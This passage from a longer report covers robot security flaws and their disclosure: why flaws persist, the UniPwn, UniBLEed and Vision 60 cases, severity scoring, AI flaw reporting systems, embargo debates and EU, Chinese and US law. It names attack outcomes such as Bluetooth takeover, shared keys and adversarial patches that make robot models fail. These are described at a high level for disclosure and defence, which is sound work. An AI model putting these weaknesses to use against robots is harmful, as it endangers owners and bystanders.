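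Open code delivered some of the benefits its supporters promise. An outside researcher, Valentin Lobstein, found the flaw, and users could read the maintainer's frank reply and restrict access to the server themselves. But no one had the time to rewrite that part of the program, which Palma thought needed almost complete replacement because the original was experimental. Meanwhile, an attacker could read the same code and discussion.

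SharkNinja, whose software is closed, could protect every owner at once by changing its own servers, while LeRobot's users each have to install a new version. In Swire's model, a defender with central control has this advantage, which depends more on who runs the system than on who can read the code.

### Secrecy, neglect and expertise

Secret software, careless manufacturers and a shortage of experts can each keep a flaw in a product for years. These problems have different causes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others, but writers on robot security often treat them as one.

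Secrecy is a better explanation for why flaws last than for why they exist, since customers who cannot see a defect will not demand a repair. But a server that requires no password is unsafe whether or not anyone can read its code, as LeRobot shows. CISA's 2020 alert *Robot Motion Servers* described one flaw that affected robots from many manufacturers, with both open and closed software.

A shortage of experts would explain why databases held so few robot flaws in 2019, but not why the flaws researchers found when they did look were so basic. If expertise had been the main obstacle, the remaining flaws should have been ones that only a specialist could find, but the worst problem with the Hookii mower was a missing password. The need for expertise had discouraged casual attackers, but manufacturers had not created that obstacle and could not preserve it, and AI tools may now remove it.

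Neglect is the explanation that fits the most cases. IOActive recommended authentication and encryption in 2017, when both were already routine on ordinary computers, and the robots of 2026 still lacked them. MiR, which makes mobile robots for warehouses, shipped machines with well-known default passwords that it also printed in its manuals, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270*. Hypershell and Yarbo left flaws unfixed after outsiders had described them or offered to, so neither company can plead ignorance.

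The published record probably makes neglect look more common than it is. Companies that test their robots and fix the flaws before release leave researchers nothing to publish, and the security firms that publish most of the findings have little reason to write about a robot they failed to break into. Readers also cannot fully separate neglect from secrecy using this record, since a manufacturer may be careless partly because it expects nobody to look.

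Hookii could have kept all its software secret and still given each mower its own password, so that breaking into one would not have revealed the passwords to the other 267. Publishing the software with the shared password still in it would have made the attack easier.

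## How robot weaknesses are disclosed, and what the law requires

Coordinated disclosure gives a company in Hookii's position time to replace the shared password before anyone describes it in public. People in computer security have used the practice for about 30 years, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024).

### From report to publication

VicOne LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets out a version for robots, based on the international standard ISO/IEC 29147. Including the negotiation over timing, the procedure has five steps:

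1. The researcher sends the vendor, or a coordinator such as a national cybersecurity agency, a description of the flaw and evidence that it works.
2. The recipient reproduces the flaw, confirms it and reserves a CVE number.
3. The two sides agree on a delay, during which the researcher stays silent. For software, 90 days is a common limit.
4. The vendor prepares a fix and gets it to owners.
5. The researcher, the vendor or the coordinator publishes the flaw, the affected versions and what owners should do.

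Disclosure can fail at any step. Researchers need somewhere to send a report, but *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that only 64% of the 264 AI vendors it studied had a channel for reports. Someone must also be able to reproduce a flaw to confirm it and judge its severity, but *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* found that many reports of robot flaws barely explained how the researcher had found them.

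The delay works because the vendor wants to finish a fix before publication and the researcher expects that fix. If the vendor does nothing, the researcher has little reason to keep waiting. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) argues that publication can then at least warn owners and point them to workarounds.

### Three disclosures compared

Unitree has been through this procedure at least twice, with very different results. Ghost Robotics, which makes the four-legged Vision 60, provides a third case.

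| | UniPwn | UniBLEed | Vision 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots affected | Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | Unitree G1 EDU | Ghost Robotics Vision 60 |
| Access needed | Bluetooth range | Bluetooth range and, at first, any Unitree account | The robot's own Wi-Fi or local network |
| Result | Full control | Full control | Live video and control of movement |
| First contact | May 2025 | About May or June 2026 | Not public |
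| Publication | 20 September 2025 | 27 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Fixed by then | Nothing | The cloud service, but not the firmware | Nothing reported |
| Afterwards | Unitree promised updates on 29 September | New firmware reported on 1 September | Still no fix reported in December |

#### UniPwn

Reports differ on when the UniPwn disclosure began. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* gives April 2025 in one place and 14 May in another, while IEEE RAS says May. Counting from 14 May, Makris and Finisterre waited 129 days before going public, well over the usual 90 days. Unitree created an email address for security reports after two weeks of discussion, and stopped answering in July.

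The flaw became public in stages. Makris posted the robots' shared encryption keys on X in July, about two months before the full announcement, which gave skilled attackers a head start. The demonstration that he and Finisterre released only restarted the robot, although the same access would have allowed much worse attacks. The catalogue entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), followed on 26 September, so anyone who relied on the CVE list learned of the flaw six days after the full announcement.

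Three days later, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them soon. Either the fixes were easy or the company had started on them before publication, and either way it could have told the researchers. Meanwhile, owners could turn off Bluetooth and put the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network, but only if they knew about the problem. Makris had tried to warn a British police force that was testing a Go2, but says it ignored him.

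#### UniBLEed

Olivier Laflamme had a much better experience with the same company a year later. According to Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Laflamme described the collaboration as close to ideal. Unitree's cloud service had been giving a robot's secret key to any account holder who asked, without checking who owned the robot. The company added an ownership check between 1 July and 6 August 2026, and Laflamme published three weeks later.

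That repair blocked the attack as he had demonstrated it, but did not make the robot itself safe. An attacker could still get in with an account tied to the target robot or a key obtained before the repair, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) in the Russian magazine Хакер.

Reports about the firmware fix differ. On 28 August, The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could not identify any fixed version. On 2 September, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws, but that it was unclear whether owners could install them. In December, Modern Robotics cited Laflamme as saying that firmware 1.5.5.0 was released on 1 September. These reports can all be true if news of the release took a few days to spread. Laflamme had not checked whether the new version stops the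 attack.

The sources also disagree about his reward. Paganini quotes Laflamme's timeline, which lists a $5,000 payment on 6 August, with $4,000 for one attack and $1,000 for the other. Modern Robotics gives $6,700. A later payment of $1,700 would explain the difference, but neither source mentions one. Sources also differ on which robots are affected. Paganini writes that the attack worked on any G1 in range, whereas The Hacker News says the findings concern the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model.

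#### Vision 60

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, coordinated the disclosure of three flaws in the Vision 60 robot. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. INCIBE's catalogue record shows that the agency reserved a number for one of the flaws on 23 June 2026. It published all three 34 days later. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), the agency's advisory, reports no solution.

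The previous October, INCIBE had published three different flaws in the same robot in an advisory with the same title, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025). It reported no solution then either. INCIBE does not say in either advisory whether Ghost Robotics disputed the findings, was working on repairs or never replied. A military customer can at least use the advisories to tighten access to the robot's network, which it would not have known to do if INCIBE had waited indefinitely to publish.

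The two Unitree cases involve the same manufacturer and the same kind of wireless access, so they probably differ because of how the company handled the reports. By 2026 Unitree was paying researchers and replying to them. The bad publicity of 2025 may have contributed to that, though two cases are too few to prove it.

### Where the procedure breaks down

If the researcher instead finds a weakness in a model, such as π0 failing when someone moves the camera, it isn't obvious whom to tell, because no single party is responsible for the whole problem. One team may have trained the public model the VLA was built on, another may have trained the VLA, and a robot company may have adapted the VLA to its own arm. The hospital that bolted the camera to the wall could also prevent the failure.

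Each of them may also reject the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that only 18% of the 264 vendors explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies. The policies excluded issues with AI features more often than any other category. A robot company could describe a failure that occurs when a camera is moved as a limit of the product, and tell users in the manual not to move it.

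If ten companies use related models, the researcher has to find and contact all ten. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that researchers had come to them several times with flaws affecting more than one AI developer. The usual solution was to submit a separate report to each developer, because recipients do not normally pass reports on. A leak also becomes more likely as more companies receive the report. If each of ten companies had an independent 5% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%.

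When retraining only reduces a weakness, the agreed delay before publication has no clear end, because somebody has to decide how much improvement is enough. With UniBLEed, by contrast, the researcher could wait for a specific change to a server. If ten companies need to retrain, they will finish at different times, and publishing after the first one finishes exposes the customers of the other nine.

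#### Scoring severity

Vendors use severity scores to decide which flaws to repair first. The standard system, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and mainly measures whether an attacker can read data, change it or make a system unavailable. The missing password on the Vision 60 robot scored 8.7. A smart lamp with the same fault could get the same basic score, even though only the robot can walk into people.

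*Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (2018) proposed a robot version of the system, in which the analyst can multiply the weight given to physical safety by 0.5 to 1.5. That helps with the lamp but not much with the camera, because both systems were designed for flaws that an attacker either can or can't exploit. Neither has an obvious way to score a failure that happens in 84% of attempts with one model and 34% with a closely related one.

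*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes separate catalogue numbers and severity scores for AI vulnerabilities, with a field for partial remedies. A score for robots would also need to account for the failure rate without an attack, the number of trials and whether anyone had tested a physical machine. Otherwise, a robot that drops a cup half the time even without an attack could appear to have a serious security problem.

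### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposed extending the software procedure to failures that come from training. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published by Longpre and other researchers in 2025, made a broader proposal for standard report forms, legal protection for good-faith testers and a centre that passes each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre might work. Organisations would subscribe to tags, so Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models.

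FLARE-AI implements part of this idea. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, which collected between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Eight coordinated with other organisations, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so FLARE-AI has six required fields and shows further questions depending on the answers. One submission can go to several developers, coordinators and databases. A reporter who distrusts the system can also download the finished report and send it privately.

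None of the 12 systems is specific to robots, and the experts came mostly from AI companies, universities and security organisations. The form covers details that developers need to find the fault, such as the model version and how the user accessed it. For a robot, it would also have to cover the type of body, the camera positions, the exact change that caused the failure and how many attempts the researcher made. For example, a company cannot reproduce a failure caused by moving the camera without knowing how far the camera moved.

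Tags could solve the problem of not knowing which earlier model a robot's model was built from. A robot company that keeps this secret could subscribe to reports about the earlier model without telling the public. The centre would then hold a confidential list of which robots use models derived from which earlier ones, and that list would be valuable to an attacker. Tags for owners might be even more useful, because a clinic can tighten a camera bracket long before the manufacturer retrains its model.

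A centre cannot make companies act. Hypershell could still refuse reports, and Ghost Robotics could still leave INCIBE with nothing to announce. But once several parties have received a report, one company's silence no longer keeps everyone else uninformed.

### How much to release

Researchers can publish some of the five levels of detail about a finding immediately and hold others back.

| Level of detail | Suitable default | When to be more careful |
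|---|---|---|
| Category names | Full release | Rarely |
| Parameter ranges | Full release | If a range points to one damaging setting in a product on sale |
| Failure rates | Full release for public models | For a named closed product, delay until a fixed date |
| Runnable cases | Full release of ordinary tests | Restrict access to worst-case settings that a search has found |
| Optimised attack files | Restricted access for testers | Withhold if the attack works on robots in use and no remedy exists |

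Delaying publication is useful only if someone acts in the meantime. For failure rates on a closed robot, the company could use the time to retrain the model or warn its customers. With a public model, anyone can run the tests, so a delay mostly keeps the results from buyers. The same reasoning favours publishing category names immediately, since owners can act on them with basic tools.

Restricted access means sharing material only with people who agree to conditions, such as developers, testing laboratories and university groups. It suits attack files because someone has to run the old attacks to find out whether a repair works. The public paper can still describe the size of the effect and the access an attacker needs. The drawback is that somebody has to choose who gets access, and students and small companies are likely to be refused or never to apply. Held-out test items have the same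 problem.

Withholding all details of a flaw is hard to justify for long if owners could use them to protect themselves. The UniPwn researchers took a more moderate approach with their restart demonstration, which proved that the flaw was real without supplying a program for steering the robot. But they also released the shared keys, which made this restraint less effective.

### When other people can find the same flaw

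People who delay disclosure assume that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. In April and May 2026, open-source developers debated this assumption on oss-security, a public mailing list. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that his projects faced a flood of reports from researchers using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find the same flaws with the same tools, and to stop handling them in secret.

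Jacob Bachmeyer agreed that such flaws should already count as publicly known. Tarreau (2026), who maintains open-source software, went further in the same thread. He had predicted the end of embargoes, the agreed periods of silence about a flaw, and thought they now worked against security because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. He merges and releases fixes quickly, leaving needless detail about the flaw out of the public notes.

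A day after his first message, Stanley gave further reasons for openness. His projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but managing so many reports in private was causing accidental leaks. Public reports would also let more people help with repairs. He then listed replies from colleagues who preferred the existing system. They said that some AI services promise not to learn from what business customers enter, and that new information takes around six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the embargo. They also said that finding flaws with AI still takes time and money, so "anyone could find it" is no more true than it was before.

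By 20 May, the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that run the internet's address system seemed to be reaching Stanley's conclusion (Coopersmith, 2026). The main objection came from ROI AI (2026), apparently a company's account, which called publishing reports careless and said that it used language models to collect flaws from developers' public discussions. It also complained that OpenStack, a large open-source project, had made one of its reports public, and said that it would not have reported the flaw had it known this would happen. Bachmeyer (2026) suspected that a machine was writing these messages. Whether or not that is true, publishing reports has a real drawback, because researchers who want discretion may stop submitting them.

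Neither side offered measurements of how often two people find the same flaw. ROI AI said that nobody had marked any of its dozen reports as duplicates, but Bachmeyer pointed out that overwhelmed maintainers often don't reply. The effect of the missing number is easy to show. If the chance that an attacker rediscovers a flaw is q each week, then over w weeks:

P(rediscovery) = 1 − (1 − q)ʷ

If q is 5% a week (an invented figure), the chance is about 10% over two weeks and 49% over 13 weeks, or roughly 90 days. If q is 0.5% a week, the chance over 13 weeks is only about 6%, and waiting for a good repair would usually make sense.

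For robots, q depends on what a searcher needs to find a flaw. Flaws in a public model such as π0 are easy to rediscover. A flaw in the Unitree G1 is harder to find, because the robot costs about $20,000 and Laflamme spent roughly three months on it. The consumer robots that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined fall between the two. The researchers expect AI tools to produce more reports than the present system can handle, and they describe robot makers' reporting channels as underdeveloped.

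Tarreau's solution also depends on having a repair ready. A developer who can fix a program in an afternoon has little use for a 90-day embargo. A robot company that needs eight months to collect demonstrations and retrain can't rely on a quick repair, and it would still be working when the six-month lag that Stanley's colleagues found reassuring ran out. For a weakness like that, a short delay followed by advice on cameras, guards and access seems better than a very long embargo or immediate release of the worst settings.

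### Laws in the European Union

Three European laws apply to different parts of the problem.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most connected products, including robots. It excludes medical devices and road vehicles, which have their own rules, and products made exclusively for defence. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products already on the market. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

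A researcher's private discovery doesn't trigger this reporting duty. INCIBE lists no exploitation of the Vision 60 flaws, and the published accounts of UniBLEed describe Laflamme's own tests, so on those facts neither case would have had to be reported. The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to repair vulnerabilities without delay, provide a contact address and maintain a coordinated disclosure policy. They can postpone publishing details of a repaired flaw until users have had a chance to install the update.

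The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that using a computed patch, a picture designed to make a robot fail, plausibly counts as exploiting one. The 24-hour limit starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. That may never happen, because a robot that fails after somebody places such a picture on the table looks much like one that failed by itself.

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It will require control systems to withstand accidental influences and reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. It also has special rules for machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour. The Regulation therefore covers a weakness in a model if that weakness can cause dangerous movement. A robot that merely fails to complete a task when someone moves the camera may still comply.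 The Regulation sets no timetable for disclosing flaws to the public.

Article 15 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) addresses model weaknesses most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to cope with errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, which covers many natural perturbations. It also requires appropriate protection against inputs designed to make the model err and against tampering with training data. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but need not publish failure rates for every kind of perturbation.

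These duties are not yet in force, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, so a robot that sorts socks may be exempt. Industrial robots are a harder case, because legislators negotiating the amendments argued over how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlap. Manufacturers should rely on the amended text, not the 2024 version. Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, which Longpre and colleagues cite as a reason to standardise reporting.

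### China and the United States

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A manufacturer must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish details of a flaw before the manufacturer has provided a remedy. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the need with the manufacturer and notify the authorities, who make their own assessment. The rules also ban releasing tools made for exploiting flaws and giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the manufacturer.

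A researcher in China who found the UniPwn flaws would have needed official review before doing what Makris and Finisterre did. They could have told Unitree, but could not lawfully have sent the unpublished report to an international centre of the kind Longpre proposes. The state would probably learn about the flaw before most owners did. The rules were written for network products and don't mention learned failures, so it is unclear whether they cover a published list of camera angles at which a robot drops things.

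The United States has no general federal law requiring robot makers to accept or publish reports of security flaws, though makers of connected medical devices need a plan for coordinated disclosure. Researchers have limited legal protection. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law, but a company can still sue. An exemption from copyright law, renewed in 2024 until October 2027, lets researchers bypass digital locks on devices they have lawfully acquired, if they test in a way designed to avoid harm. The exemption does not protect them from liability under other laws or under a contract that forbids testing.

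In the same 2024 review, the Copyright Office declined to recommend a separate exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, reasoning that many of the obstacles researchers described had other causes, such as companies' terms of service. A researcher who buys a robot, turns its camera by 13 degrees and counts the failures hardly needs the exemption, because this bypasses no digital lock. Extracting a secret model from the robot to find out why it failed may require the exemption, and the researcher would still risk a lawsuit over trade secrets.
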